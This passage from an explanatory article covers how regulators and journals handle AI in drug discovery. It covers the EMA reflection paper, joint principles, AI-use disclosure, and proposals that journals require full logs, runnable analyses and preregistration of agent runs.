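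The closest European counterpart is a reflection paper that the European Medicines Agency adopted in 2024. It treats AI in drug discovery as low risk for regulators, but expects stricter standards if the results become part of the evidence for approval. In January 2026, the two agencies published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development. Officials from both agencies said in June that their collaboration was influencing their policies, according to RAPS's *DIA*. Principles and reflection papers leave companies much freedom in how they show that a model is reliable.

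Most agent-written claims will reach a journal long before they reach a regulator, if they reach a regulator at all. Many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI and do not accept an AI system as an author. A reviewer can learn from this disclosure that an agent did some of the work, but not how many analyses it tried. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code from the whole process. Fa and Culjak would add a runnable version of the analysis, so that a reviewer can have another agent try to refute the main claim.

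Such rules would help most with errors in computational work, and they would be hard to enforce fully. One long run can produce more code than a volunteer reviewer will read, and some logs contain patients' data or a company's unpublished molecules. A researcher could also run an agent ten times and submit only the log of the best run. To prevent that, journals would have to require researchers to register the question and the planned analysis before the first run, much as medical journals already do for clinical trials.
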